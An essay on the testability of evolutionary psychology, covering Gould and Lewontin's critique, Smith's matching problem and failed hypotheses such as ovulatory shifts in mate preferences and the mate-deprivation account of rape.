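One well-known hypothesis is that disgust evolved to protect people from disease. It claims that people today have a psychological mechanism that makes them recoil from likely sources of infection. It also makes a claim about evolutionary history, that this mechanism exists because ancestors who had it caught fewer diseases and left more descendants. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) points out that most other psychological hypotheses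 make no claim about evolutionary history.

Psychologists can test the claim about the present with ordinary experiments. Costello and colleagues say the claim would be doubtful if people found harmless things as disgusting as infectious ones, or if disgust had no connection with avoiding disease. If the mechanism doesn't exist, natural selection can't have produced it, so the claim about the past fails too.

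A successful experiment provides much less evidence about the past, since children might learn disgust from their parents. Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the mechanism exists, and a 40 per cent chance that it evolved to prevent disease if it exists. The chance that both claims are true is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Experiments that prove only that the mechanism exists can raise this to at most 40 per cent. To raise it further, the psychologist needs evidence that would be surprising if disgust were learnt or were a by-product of something else.

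Biologists who study other animals can sometimes watch selection happen. In the 1970s John Endler moved guppies from a stream in Trinidad with dangerous predators to one where the predators were much less dangerous. Within two years, or about 15 generations, the males had become more colourful, as he expected if bright colours attract both mates and predators. An experiment on people would take nearly 400 years to cover as many generations. No ethics committee would let psychologists choose people's partners, or raise children in isolation to see which fears develop without teaching. Even if someone ran a selection experiment on people, it would show how selection acts under the experimenters' conditions, which might differ from those our ancestors lived in.

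### Evidence of design

The biologist George Williams set a demanding standard for calling a trait an adaptation in "The Scientific Study of Adaptation", a chapter of his 1966 book. Biologists need clear evidence that natural selection shaped a mechanism to produce the trait's useful effect. Without that evidence, they should assume that the effect results from physical laws or is a side effect of some other adaptation. For example, Williams accepted that turtles leave the sea in order to lay eggs, but he didn't accept that lemmings enter it in order to commit suicide.

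His model case was the eye. It has transparent lenses, a dark membrane at exactly the distance where the lenses form an image, and a nerve from the membrane to the brain. This arrangement would be an extraordinary coincidence if the eye had not evolved for seeing.

By this standard, counting how many children people have today is a poor test of an adaptation. Williams suggested that an instinct for choosing the sweetest fruit once led people to ripe, nutritious food, and now leads many people to eat sweets. The instinct could be an adaptation even if it harms people today. It is also possible for a trait that is helpful now to have arisen for some other reason.

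Williams admitted that biologists mostly recognise design by intuition, and expected that they would soon need agreed criteria. Intuition works well for the eye because optics shows where the membrane has to be. Psychologists seldom have a comparable theory of what a well-designed mind would do. They can partly compensate by predicting details before looking for them. For example, Costello and colleagues describe a hypothesis that men prefer women whose lower backs curve in the way that best withstands pregnancy. Psychologists used orthopaedic research to work out an ideal angle of about 45.5 degrees before testing men's preferences.

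### Gould and Lewontin's charge

The best-known attack on adaptive explanations is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin. They accused biologists of reasoning like Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought noses were made to carry spectacles. Gould had already borrowed Kipling's phrase "just-so stories" for explanations that biologists accept because they sound plausible.

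Their argument begins with how biologists divide organisms into traits. The human chin results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw, and biologists who treated it as a single trait with its own explanation got its origin wrong. Psychologists face a harder version of the problem, because they can't see where one mental trait ends and another begins. Jealousy might be a distinct mechanism, several mechanisms, or one result of a general fear of losing something valuable.

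Gould and Lewontin also argued that biologists neglect by-products. When builders rest a dome on four round arches, they unavoidably create tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, artists fitted a mosaic into each spandrel so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the mosaics. Similarly, if blushing turned out to help people attract mates, that would not explain why blood is red.

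Chance is another alternative. A new mutation with a reproductive advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of becoming established, so a 1 per cent advantage gives it about a 2 per cent chance. Slightly harmful variants can also take over a small population by luck. Gould and Lewontin calculated that this is common when the population size multiplied by the disadvantage is about 1 or less, as with a 0.1 per cent disadvantage in a population of 1,000. People can also fit their surroundings well because of how they grew up or what their culture taught them, without any genetic change.

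Gould and Lewontin's most serious complaint was that when one adaptive story fails, biologists replace it with another. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and were aggressive towards their mates the first time, but much less so later. Barash's explanation was that a male needs to guard against rivals fertilising his mate's eggs only until she lays them. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might have recognised the dummy from the first time. To find out, Barash could have shown some males the model for the first time after their mates had laid.

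When other biologists repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The biologists suggested that replacement females were scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would be less likely to find another. They added that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory, as they presumed any careful study would. Gould and Lewontin asked "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

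Barash's hypothesis was testable, at least if he meant it to cover other bluebirds, and the evidence went against it. The new explanation was testable too, because biologists could count unmated females in both species. But nobody tested the assumption that the males' behaviour was an adaptation of some kind. If each new explanation has a 20 per cent chance of fitting the known facts by luck, the chance that at least one of ten fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Particle physicists have the same problem when they search many places for a bump in their data, but they can estimate how many places they searched, while biologists rarely record how many explanations they considered.

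Costello and colleagues reply that Gould and Lewontin wrote mainly about other animals, before modern evolutionary psychology emerged in the late 1980s, and that researchers in the field have since run many tests. They also argue that researchers can legitimately start from an observed behaviour and work back to a possible function, as long as the resulting hypothesis makes new predictions. I think both replies are fair. But when Costello and colleagues defend competition between evolutionary hypotheses, they mostly mean competition between different adaptations. Gould and Lewontin wanted by-products and chance considered as explanations too.

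### How far a failed prediction reaches

Defenders of evolutionary psychology divide its claims into four levels. The right-hand column of this table gives my reading of when a failed prediction threatens each one.

| Level | Example | What would threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary theory | Natural selection produces complex adaptations | Practically no result in psychology, since the evidence comes from all of biology |
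| Middle-level theory | The sex that invests more in offspring is choosier about mates | Failures in several species, or in a case chosen to test the theory |
| Hypothesis | Women are choosier than men about sexual partners | Failures that auxiliary assumptions can't plausibly explain |
| Prediction | Women want more time than men before deciding to have sex | One good study that finds otherwise |

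The middle-level theory in the table is Robert Trivers's 1972 theory of parental investment. Biologists tested it in species whose males invest more in the young than females do, such as Mormon crickets, red phalaropes and some pipefish. If Trivers was right, the males of these species should be choosy and the females should compete for them. Costello and colleagues report both behaviors, and say that the opposite result would have refuted the theory. The test was risky because the theory predicted the reverse of the usual pattern. The result is only indirect evidence about people, because human sex differences could have other causes.

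In other cases, a failed prediction calls only the hypothesis into question. Psychologists predicted that women would tend to divorce men who fail to provide for them, but this pattern is less consistent across cultures than women's stated preferences. Costello and colleagues point out that some countries forbid women to divorce, and that some women stay because they fear violence. These explanations are testable because, if they are right, the pattern should be clearer where women can leave freely and safely.

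Psychologists also once predicted that calling a rival promiscuous would always make her less attractive to men. They now say that it makes her less attractive to men who want a lasting partner but may make her more attractive to men who want a brief affair. This revision adds a prediction, so it isn't ad hoc in Popper's sense.

Costello and colleagues suggest that a prediction cannot falsify a hypothesis if the hypothesis could still be true when the prediction fails. This test is too strict. An auxiliary assumption could nearly always be at fault instead, even for general relativity and the 1919 eclipse. The test also conflicts with their own view that researchers may revise auxiliary assumptions after a failure. It is better to ask how surprising the failure would be if the hypothesis were true.

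The four levels fit Lakatos's picture of a research programme. Ketelaar and Ellis (2000), in *Are evolutionary explanations unfalsifiable?*, treated the general principles of evolutionary theory as the hard core and the other three levels as the protective belt. They argued that critics who call the field unfalsifiable rely on a mistaken Popperian view of science. They considered the programme progressive because it has accounted for apparent anomalies and produced new predictions. They also saw competition between evolutionary explanations of the same behaviour as a normal part of the programme.

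Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, objects that this core is far too broad. It would place every field that relies on natural selection in the same programme, including the molecular study of insects and even Gould and Lewontin's own approach. It also obscures what the dispute is about, because nearly all the field's critics accept that natural selection shaped the mind, as Woodward and Cowie note in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*.

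Critics object to narrower assumptions, such as those of the Santa Barbara school. Two of its leading members, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, hold that the mind consists of many specialised programs that evolved among hunter-gatherers. Egeland points out that many evolutionary psychologists don't accept all of this, so it can't be the core of the whole field either.

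Psychologists are right not to abandon the theory of natural selection over a surprising questionnaire result, just as physicists were right not to abandon relativity when OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. But this gives psychologists no reason to protect the assumption that a particular mental trait is an adaptation, because that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

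In 2004 the psychologists David Schmitt and June Pilcher listed eight kinds of evidence that bear on whether a trait is an adaptation:

- theory, including models of how selection would act
- psychological tests and surveys
- medical evidence, for example on fertility and health
- physiology, including hormones and brain activity
- genetics
- comparisons with other species
- studies of hunter-gatherers
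- comparisons between cultures.

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of evidence has limits. People may report their own feelings inaccurately, for example, and genetic studies can show that differences between people are inherited without revealing a design that everyone shares. They therefore look for agreement between several kinds, and say this holds evolutionary psychology to a higher standard than many other behavioural sciences. But evolutionary psychologists also claim more, so they need more evidence.

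Agreement among several results is weaker evidence that a trait is an adaptation if something else could have caused them all. If each of five independent results is twice as likely when the trait is an adaptation as when it isn't, their combined likelihood ratio is 2⁵, or 32. But if one widespread cultural belief could have produced all five, the combined ratio may be little more than 2.

The philosopher David Buller describes a possible case of this in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*. David Buss, a co-author of the 2026 article, had argued that men evolved to be especially sensitive to sexual infidelity and women to emotional infidelity. His main evidence was questionnaires asking people which they would find worse. Buller suggests that both sexes have the same capacity for jealousy, which responds to whatever seems to threaten the relationship. Many people believe that women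 seldom have sex without emotional attachment, so a man may see a woman's sexual infidelity as the greater threat. Repeating the questionnaires wouldn't show who is right, because both explanations predict the same answers. Psychologists could instead compare people who hold different beliefs about what infidelity means.

Comparing cultures can help rule out local customs as an explanation. But evolutionary psychologists expect the mechanism to be universal and the behaviour it produces to vary with circumstances. This is reasonable, since people can share the ability to tan without all having a tan. A cultural difference therefore counts against a hypothesis only if psychologists have said in advance how the mechanism responds to different conditions.

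### Missing historical evidence

Lewontin later argued that we may never know how human thinking evolved. To find out, scientists would need evidence of how our ancestors' minds differed, whether children inherited those differences, and whether the differences affected how many children survived. The philosopher Robert Richardson made a similar argument and called the field's favoured hypotheses "speculation disguised as results".

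Buller adds that descriptions of ancestral problems tend to be either too vague or too speculative. Our ancestors certainly had to attract mates, but bowerbirds do this by building decorated structures and hangingflies by offering captured prey, so the problem alone doesn't show how humans solved it. A more exact description would require details of ancestral social life, and fossils preserve very little evidence of those. Modern hunter-gatherers are an unreliable guide because their ways of life vary so much.

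What counts as a problem also depends on the animal. In Lewontin's example, a stone at the foot of a tree matters to a thrush, which uses stones to break snail shells, but not to a woodpecker. We would already need to know something about ancient people's minds to know which features of the environment mattered to them.

Evolutionary psychologists reply that their hypotheses, like those of palaeontologists, have consequences that researchers can check today. Costello and colleagues call the design of the mind a collection of "living fossils". But fractured quartz was good evidence of the meteorite impact only because volcanoes don't produce it. Similarly, a common fear of snakes is good evidence of ancestral selection only if it has features that learning or culture would not produce.

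The missing history matters more for some hypotheses than for others. The disgust hypothesis requires that infectious disease killed people in the past, which is not in doubt. A hypothesis about how ancestral groups punished cheats or chose leaders depends on details that are much harder to establish.

### Smith's matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argued that evolutionary psychology, as currently understood, is impossible. In her view, evolutionary psychologists must show that a mechanism in people today has the same function as one in their distant ancestors, descends from it, and has kept its function because of that descent. She calls this the matching problem.

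A similarity between ancient and modern people isn't enough to show that an ability is an adaptation, because both groups might have developed it through experience. Reading, for example, is complex and useful, and nearly everyone in some countries learns to do it, but people invented writing far too recently for reading to be an adaptation.

In a summary for the website ProSocial World, *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), Smith also argues that psychologists have no good way to tell which mechanism is which. If they identify a behaviour by its evolved function, they assume what they need to prove. Identifying mechanisms by the behaviours they cause, and behaviours by the mechanisms that cause them, is circular.

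Independent evidence of a mechanism can keep the argument from being circular. For instance, some people with brain injuries can no longer recognise faces but still recognise most objects. This suggests that recognising faces depends on a partly separate mechanism, whatever its evolutionary history.

The anthropologist Edward Hagen replied in ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible* that Smith had solved her own problem. She accepts that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it. If they do, our ancestors almost certainly had it too. Hagen argues that psychologists can use the same method for traits such as spatial memory, maternal care and the avoidance of infection, although the evidence is stronger for some than others.

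Hagen concedes that traits found only in humans are harder to test. Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, but our last common ancestor with them lived about six million years ago, and they have no language. Buller makes the same point about the extinct species that were closer to us, whose minds nobody can study. He contrasts such traits with the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects people against malaria, and biologists could show this by comparing populations with and without the gene. A psychological trait that all humans have and no other species has can't be tested by comparing either species or human populations.

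Genetics may eventually help test these hypotheses. Rare mutations in a gene called FOXP2 disrupt language, and some DNA that regulates it changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But Hagen calls this evidence suggestive at best, because the gene has other effects and selection might have favoured one of those.

He also argues that Smith's conditions give critics more ways to refute a hypothesis, which makes it more testable. This is true of falsifiability in Popper's logical sense, but a condition that nobody can check doesn't make the hypothesis any easier to test in practice.

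In *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne objected that Smith's standard would rule out much of evolutionary biology. Nobody can show directly that a trait was useful to an animal's ancestors, so biologists look for the best explanation and gain confidence in it as its predictions succeed. Coyne granted that a lot of evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling, often based on small samples.

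Smith had denied asking for more than biologists normally provide. She says biologists can use experiments, comparisons between species, fossils and models of the best possible design, but that these are mostly unavailable or uninformative for the human mind. Coyne's reply is a good answer to a demand for proof, but Smith is right that psychologists often have fewer of these tools. Her argument gives a good reason to be less confident about a trait's history when no other species shares the trait, though it doesn't show that evolutionary psychology is impossible.

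### The 2026 exchange

Costello and colleagues published their defence of evolutionary psychology in *American Psychologist* because they thought too many academics still called the field unfalsifiable. They cite a survey in which 111 academics rated their agreement with that criticism on a five-point scale. The average was 2.89, close to the middle, so the academics were perhaps divided on the criticism rather than convinced by it.

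In *Components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable*, a commentary on the article, Moore (2025) accepts that some parts of the theory can fail tests but says that its Lakatosian framework protects the core assumptions. He adds that falsifiability doesn't make a theory good. In his view, natural selection only affects which traits become common in later generations, while development builds the traits in each individual. He concludes that developmental explanations will always be more useful than evolutionary ones, which will often be superfluous.

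Selection acting over many generations can do more than Moore suggests, though he is right that it doesn't build anyone's brain. Suppose a useful mechanism depends on three genetic changes, each carried by one person in a thousand. If people inherit them independently, only about one in a billion will have all three. But if each change is useful by itself, selection can make them common one after another until nearly everyone has the combination. Selection therefore helps to explain why the genes involved are now so common, while development explains how a child comes to have the mechanism.

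His charge that the explanations are superfluous is harder to answer. Two psychologists who agree about how a mechanism works and develops may predict the same behaviour even if they disagree about why it evolved. The claim about why it evolved then adds nothing that an experiment on living people could test.

The psychologist David Geary also wrote a commentary. In their reply, *Beyond falsifiability* (2026), Costello and colleagues say that Geary and Moore agree that the hypotheses are falsifiable. They accept Moore's point that a good theory needs more than falsifiability, and list other strengths, such as making sense of odd findings, connecting psychology with the rest of biology and leading researchers to new discoveries. They say they know of no other general theory of psychology with so many strengths.

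Making sense of odd findings isn't enough to support a theory, since Adler's could make sense of any case after the event. Leading researchers to new discoveries is a better reply to Moore, but it is mainly a reason to pursue evolutionary ideas, because a psychologist might start from a false story about the past and still discover something true about the mind. The discovery supports the story only if it would have been less likely had the mechanism arisen another way.

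## How evolutionary psychology hypotheses have fared in tests

To answer the charge that evolutionary psychology can't be tested, Costello and colleagues describe three of its hypotheses that they think have failed. They searched the literature for failures and picked the most convincing ones, so the three cases show that evolutionary hypotheses can fail tests, but not how often they do. The best known of the three is that women's taste in men changes over the menstrual cycle.

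### The claim that women's preferences shift

According to the dual-mating hypothesis, ancestral women could gain good genes for their children and help raising them from men, but often not both from the same man. Masculine men supposedly had better genes but were less willing to stay. A woman might therefore have done best by settling down with a reliable man and having an occasional affair with a more masculine one. The affair could bring genetic benefits only if she conceived, which is possible on about six days of each cycle, ending with the day of ovulation. So natural selection should have made women more attracted to masculine men on those days, especially as short-term sexual partners.

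This reasoning assumes that masculinity is a sign of good genes. The usual argument is that testosterone makes men more masculine but weakens their immune systems, so only men with strong genes can tolerate high levels of it. Wood, Kressel and colleagues point out in *Meta-Analysis of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Women's Mate Preferences* (2014) that testosterone is inconsistently related to disease resistance. They add that the argument could predict a relationship in either direction, because high testosterone might go with poor health in men with weak genes and good health in men with strong ones.

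The prediction about preferences was much clearer. DeBruine (2009), in *Beyond just-so stories*, used it to answer critics who said that evolutionary psychologists only explain what everyone already knows. Psychologists had assumed that a person's taste in faces was fairly stable, so without an evolutionary theory they had no reason to look for monthly changes. The prediction specified only the direction of the change, not its size, but it was riskier than most because hardly anyone else would have expected the change.

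### Early successes

Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues (1999) showed women five versions of a man's face, ranging from fairly masculine to fairly feminine, and asked which was most attractive. They tested the women at two points in the menstrual cycle. DeBruine reports that the women preferred more feminine faces when they were least fertile, and this preference was half as strong when they were most fertile.

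In 1998 Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill reported that women preferred the scent of symmetrical men when they were most fertile. Other psychologists later reported shifts in preference towards deeper voices and dominant behaviour. In 2008 Gangestad and Thornhill counted 18 findings about masculine traits, of which 16 were statistically significant. But *Preferences across the Menstrual Cycle for Masculinity and Symmetry*, a 2009 study, found no shift when women rated photographs within two days of a positive ovulation test and again later in the cycle. DeBruine and others replied in 2010 that such failures should be weighed against the much larger number of successes. However, a count of published results is a good guide only if journals are equally likely to publish successes and failures.

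Researchers also had a lot of freedom in deciding which days were fertile. In 1994 Frost reported that women in the first 20 days of their cycle had a stronger preference for men with darker skin than women later in the cycle. Wood and colleagues obtained the data and tried other definitions:

| Days counted as fertile | t statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 days | 1.91 | 0.03 (one-sided), 0.06 (two-sided) |
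| First 19 days | 1.08 | 0.28 (two-sided) |
| Six most fertile days | 0.66 | 0.51 (two-sided) |

Moving the boundary by one day eliminated the result. The definition that best matched the biology gave the weakest evidence. Later authors still often cited the study as showing an effect of fertility.

The studies that found a significant shift in preferences for masculine faces by testing the same women repeatedly were also small, with an average of 40 women each. If the true average shift were 0.2 times the standard deviation of the shift across women, a study that tested 40 women twice would have a standard error of 1/√40, or about 0.16, in the same units. The measured shift would have to exceed about 0.31 to be significant. Such a study would detect the shift only about a quarter of the time, and when it did, it would overestimate the shift by more than half.

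### Two meta-analyses that disagreed

In 2014 two teams combined the existing studies and reached opposite conclusions. Kelly Gildersleeve, Martie Haselton and Melissa Fales analysed 134 effects from 50 studies. As the dual-mating hypothesis predicted, they found small shifts towards the supposed signs of good genes when women judged men as short-term partners, and none when women judged them as long-term partners.

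Wood and colleagues combined 58 reports, 13 of them unpublished, and found that women preferred masculine, dominant or symmetrical men throughout the cycle, with no special desire for short-term relationships with them when fertile. The few significant shifts occurred only in published reports, became smaller over the years, and came from studies in which researchers counted more days as fertile. This last pattern is the strongest sign of a false positive, because a real effect of fertility should be easier to detect when researchers identify the fertile days more precisely.

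Gildersleeve's team replied that the distribution of p-values in the published studies also supported a real shift. If there is no effect, a significant p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect produces more values close to zero. But this pattern can appear even when only some of the studies have detected a real effect, and selective analysis can distort it.

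In most of the studies, researchers had estimated when women ovulated from what the women reported about their periods. Neither team could correct for this weakness, so better data had to come from new studies.

### Larger studies and hormone tests

The largest of these was reported by Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018) in *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes*. They recruited 584 women, most of whom attended at least five weekly sessions. At each session, the women gave a saliva sample and looked at ten pairs of faces, each pair showing a masculinised and a feminised version of the same man. For each pair, they said which face was more attractive and by how much.

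The psychologists ran the main test on the 351 women who were not taking hormonal contraceptives. Their preferences for masculine faces were not significantly related to oestradiol, progesterone or the combination of the two that marks the fertile days. The women preferred masculine faces overall, slightly more for short-term relationships, which fits one part of the original reasoning.

Because the contraceptive pill prevents ovulation, the dual-mating hypothesis also predicts that it will weaken a woman's preference for masculine faces. Little, Burriss and colleagues, in *Oral contraceptive use in women changes preferences for male facial masculinity*, reported this effect in women who started taking the pill, but they followed only 18. Jones and colleagues followed 45 women who started or stopped. On a scale from −3.5 to 3.5, preferences for masculine faces were, if anything, 0.08 points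 stronger on the pill (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.17). The interval excludes any weakening greater than 0.02 points, so the data count against the prediction.

Three of the psychologists who worked on the study of 18 women also worked on the larger one, as did DeBruine, who had presented the shift as a success nine years earlier.

Women's preferences for bodies might change over the menstrual cycle even if their preferences for faces do not. Jünger, Kordsmeyer and colleagues, in *Fertile women evaluate male bodies as more attractive, regardless of masculinity*, tested 157 women four times each over two cycles, using urine tests to detect ovulation. The women rated 80 male bodies, shown as rotating scans without heads. They rated the bodies as more attractive when they were fertile, but the increase was no larger for masculine bodies, and it appeared only among women in relationships.

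Jünger's team had registered its hypotheses and methods in advance. "We can't change anything, so we really had to stick to that plan," Jünger told Live Science (*Nope, Women's Cycles Don't Make Them Crave Macho Men*). But the plan left room for choices because it listed the variables without specifying the exact statistical models, as Gangestad, Dinh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Psychological Cycle Shifts Redux*. Jünger's team then tested several overlapping signs of strength at once, such as arm size and measured strength, which makes it hard to detect a preference for what they have in common. If two equally good measures correlate at 0.5, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of their combination has only a 29 per cent chance of detecting the effect of either one separately.

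This is a fair criticism. Gangestad and colleagues then combined the measures of strength, used hormone levels instead of cycle phase, and found a shift that ran in opposite directions for partnered and single women. Jünger's team had predicted a larger shift in partnered women, but not a reversal in single ones. Gangestad and colleagues had not registered their combined measure in advance either, so their result is better treated as a new hypothesis than as support for the old one.

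Later studies have mostly gone against the claim that women's mate preferences shift across the ovulatory cycle. In a study described by Medical Xpress (2020), researchers showed women videos of men getting to know a woman who was off camera. Women in the fertile phase of their cycle rated every man as slightly more attractive, however he behaved. For *A longitudinal evaluation of ovulatory cycle shifts in women's mate attraction*, Stern, Kordsmeyer and Penke had 257 women rate male bodies, female bodies and objects over 1,028 sessions, and reported only weak evidence of cycle shifts.

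*Oral contraceptives and women's preferences for facial masculinity and symmetry* (Ranehill, Zethraeus and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of the pill's effect. The researchers randomly assigned 340 women to take either the pill or an identical-looking placebo for three months. Random assignment matters because women who choose to take the pill may differ from other women in lifestyle or personality. The pill changed the women's hormone levels as expected, but it had no significant effect on their preference for masculine or symmetrical faces. The researchers also compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle and looked for links between face preferences and hormone levels. Of 132 statistical tests, two were significant, fewer than the six or seven that chance alone would produce on average.

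In *Birth control pills do not alter women's preferences for masculine faces* (Dolan, 2025), Coren Apicella, one of the researchers, said the trial couldn't rule out that the pills have very small effects or affect preferences for anything other than faces.

### Refuted or gradually abandoned

In 2023 Gangestad, Haselton and two colleagues reviewed the evidence and took a more cautious position. They wrote that "claims based on early studies were likely too bold", and that any preference shifts seemed to be weak, limited to certain traits or dependent on circumstances. They still thought that at least one preference probably shifts.

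The claim that women's preference for masculine faces shifts with their hormones has been tested well enough to call it refuted. Psychologists measured hormones directly, followed hundreds of women and ran a randomised trial, and didn't find the predicted shift. Even Gangestad and colleagues accept that these preferences may not change.

The claim that some preferences shift in some women by some amount is much harder to refute. Researchers would need to test about 3,100 women twice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations. Proponents could make the claim testable by specifying which traits and which women it covers and the smallest shift they expect. Until they do, they are abandoning the original hypothesis piece by piece without proposing a new one that could be refuted.

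Some researchers have tried to separate the dual-mating hypothesis from cycle shifts, which would remove its riskiest prediction. One remaining piece of evidence is how often a child's father is someone other than the mother's partner. Costello and colleagues cite genetic studies that put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent in populations before modern contraception, which seems low if women commonly had affairs to get good genes for their children. But they admit that nobody has worked out what rate the hypothesis predicts. Jealous partners might have prevented most affairs even if women had evolved to want them.

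Defenders could also argue that women evolved to prefer men with good genes when fertile, but that masculinity is the wrong sign of those genes. Intelligence is highly heritable and attractive to women, yet studies have found no shift towards intelligent men either. Costello and colleagues suggest that women may take too long to notice a man's intelligence for it to matter in a brief affair. They offer this only as a possibility, but similar explanations could excuse a failed prediction about almost any trait.

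In this case the behavioural claim and the evolutionary one failed together. The broader theory that women evolved to be choosy about partners is unaffected. According to *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality* (Gangestad and Dinh, 2022), the finding that women feel more sexual desire when they are fertile did hold up. Natural selection could easily have favoured this increase in desire without any preference for masculine men.

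Researchers are also retesting claims about women's preferences for masculine faces. Many experiments used faces that a computer had made more or less masculine, and critics doubt that these reliably show how women judge real faces. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) used unaltered photographs instead in *No Evidence That Women's Sociosexuality or Self-Perceived Mate Value Predict Their Preferences*. Contrary to some earlier reports, women who were more open to casual sex, or who considered themselves more desirable, did not show a stronger preference for masculine faces.

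### Male homosexuality and help for relatives

Exclusive homosexuality is an evolutionary puzzle because it greatly reduces the number of children a man has. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that genes contributing to it could persist if gay men helped their relatives to raise more children. If he was right, gay men should be more generous to their relatives than straight men are.

Psychologists have tested this mainly by asking men how much they help their nieces and nephews, or would be willing to. In Samoa, the fa'afafine, who are male at birth, attracted to men and often live in a feminine role, report being somewhat more generous to their nieces and nephews than other men do. Researchers found a similar pattern among the muxes of southern Mexico, but not in a comparable group among the Urak Lawoi. In Canada, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States, gay men reported investing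 no more in their relatives' children than straight men did. An American study from 2001 found that gay men gave less money to their siblings than straight men did.

These results alone are not decisive. People may misjudge how generous they are, and families in some countries may reject gay relatives who would otherwise help. Wilson's idea might still describe ancestral societies in which relatives lived together.

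A bigger problem is the number of extra nieces and nephews the hypothesis requires. On average, a child carries half of a parent's genes, while a niece or nephew shares a quarter of an uncle's. To make up for forgoing two children, a man must therefore help his siblings raise four more than they would have raised without him. If he has two siblings who would otherwise have two children each, each would need to have four. Costello and colleagues say that no existing evidence shows an effect close to this size. This calculation tests the evolutionary claim itself, since uncles could be generous without being generous enough to keep the genes in the population.

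Costello and colleagues now favour another evolutionary explanation, that some of the genes involved in homosexuality increase the number of children women have. Researchers can test this by comparing the fertility of gay and straight men's female relatives, but it is still disputed. The main alternative is that homosexuality is a by-product of how genes and hormones affect development, with no benefit of its own. If so, we would expect Wilson's hypothesis to fail, but such a failure doesn't show which by-product explanation is right.

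### Rape and a lack of partners

In the 1980s Randy Thornhill and Nancy Thornhill proposed that men evolved to become more willing to commit rape when they had no other chance of reproducing. If this mate-deprivation hypothesis is right, men with little money, low status and few sexual partners should be the most likely to rape.

Martin Lalumière and colleagues (1996) asked 156 young heterosexual men about their sexual history, their expected earnings and whether they had ever used force to obtain sex. Neither the men's expected earnings nor their parents' income was related to using force. Men who reported more success with women were more likely to report having used force, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. Two later studies, including one of Canadian men from the general community, found a similar pattern.

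Self-reports are weak evidence about a crime. Many men will hide what they did, and those who like to boast may exaggerate their number of partners and be more open about using force. Costello and colleagues recommend checking such answers against criminal records and other evidence. But conviction records suggest the opposite, since convicted rapists tend to be poor. Costello and colleagues argue that this is because victims are less willing to report powerful men, who can retaliate or evade punishment. This is plausible, and researchers could test it with anonymous surveys of victims, which include crimes never reported to the police.

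Some of the supporting evidence is weaker still. A 2024 analysis of 200 American celebrities found high rates of sexual misconduct among the men, but journalists investigate celebrities far more closely than other people. In a survey of incels, men who define themselves by their inability to find a partner, 13.6 per cent expressed some willingness to rape if they could get away with it. Estimates for men in general range from 19 to 35 per cent, but come from other surveys.

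The Thornhills' proposed mechanism concerns what happens to a man when he loses his chances of finding a partner, but these studies compare different men. Aggressive men might have more partners and also commit more rapes, even if deprivation made each man more dangerous. Researchers would have to follow the same men over time to check this. The prediction that poor and unsuccessful men are the most likely to commit rape has failed, which removes the main reason to believe in the mechanism, but the evidence against the mechanism itself is less direct.

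The best non-evolutionary alternative is that men rape because they have power over women or feel entitled to them. This explanation correctly predicts that high-status men will often be offenders. Some evolutionary psychologists regard rape as a by-product of other features of male sexuality, but the studies did not test that view.

### What men and women want in a partner

In 1989 David Buss published the best-known test of an evolutionary hypothesis about mate preferences. He reasoned that women, who bear the physical burden of pregnancy, should care more than men about whether a partner can provide resources, and that men should care more about youth and looks, which are signs of fertility. His collaborators surveyed about 10,000 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. In every sample, men preferred younger partners and women preferred older ones. Women valued financial prospects significantly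 more than men did in 36 of the 37. In 2020 Kathryn Walter and colleagues surveyed 14,399 people in 45 countries and found the same sex differences.

The behavioural claim therefore has very strong support, and chance is not a serious explanation. But a social explanation makes many of the same predictions. Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argue that people's preferences follow from the roles that their societies give to men and women. Where men earn most of the money, a woman has good reason to want a husband who earns well, whether or not she evolved to prefer one. Men earned more than women in essentially all the countries Buss studied, so social-role theory also predicts that women nearly everywhere will care more than men about a partner's money. Finding the same difference in another 45 countries where men earn more makes it more certain that the difference exists, but does not help decide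 between the two explanations.

The two theories differ more clearly about how preferences should vary between countries. If social roles cause the sex differences in preferences, those differences should shrink as men and women become more equal. Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data in 1999 and found that, in more equal countries, men and women differed less in the age of partner they preferred and in how much they valued earnings. Walter's team found that partners were closer in age in more equal countries, as social-role theory predicts, but that gender equality did not reliably predict the sex differences in preferences for money or looks.

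Costello and colleagues go further, arguing that the social-role theorists have refused to concede. Eagly and colleagues predicted in 2004 that greater equality would reduce or eliminate many psychological sex differences. But in more equal countries, men and women differ more in some respects, including several personality traits and interest in casual sex. Costello and colleagues say this is because people with more money and freedom can act on their own preferences, which makes evolved differences more visible. Some of their opponents suggest that more equal countries have stronger gender stereotypes. Costello and colleagues reject this as an explanation devised after the results were known.

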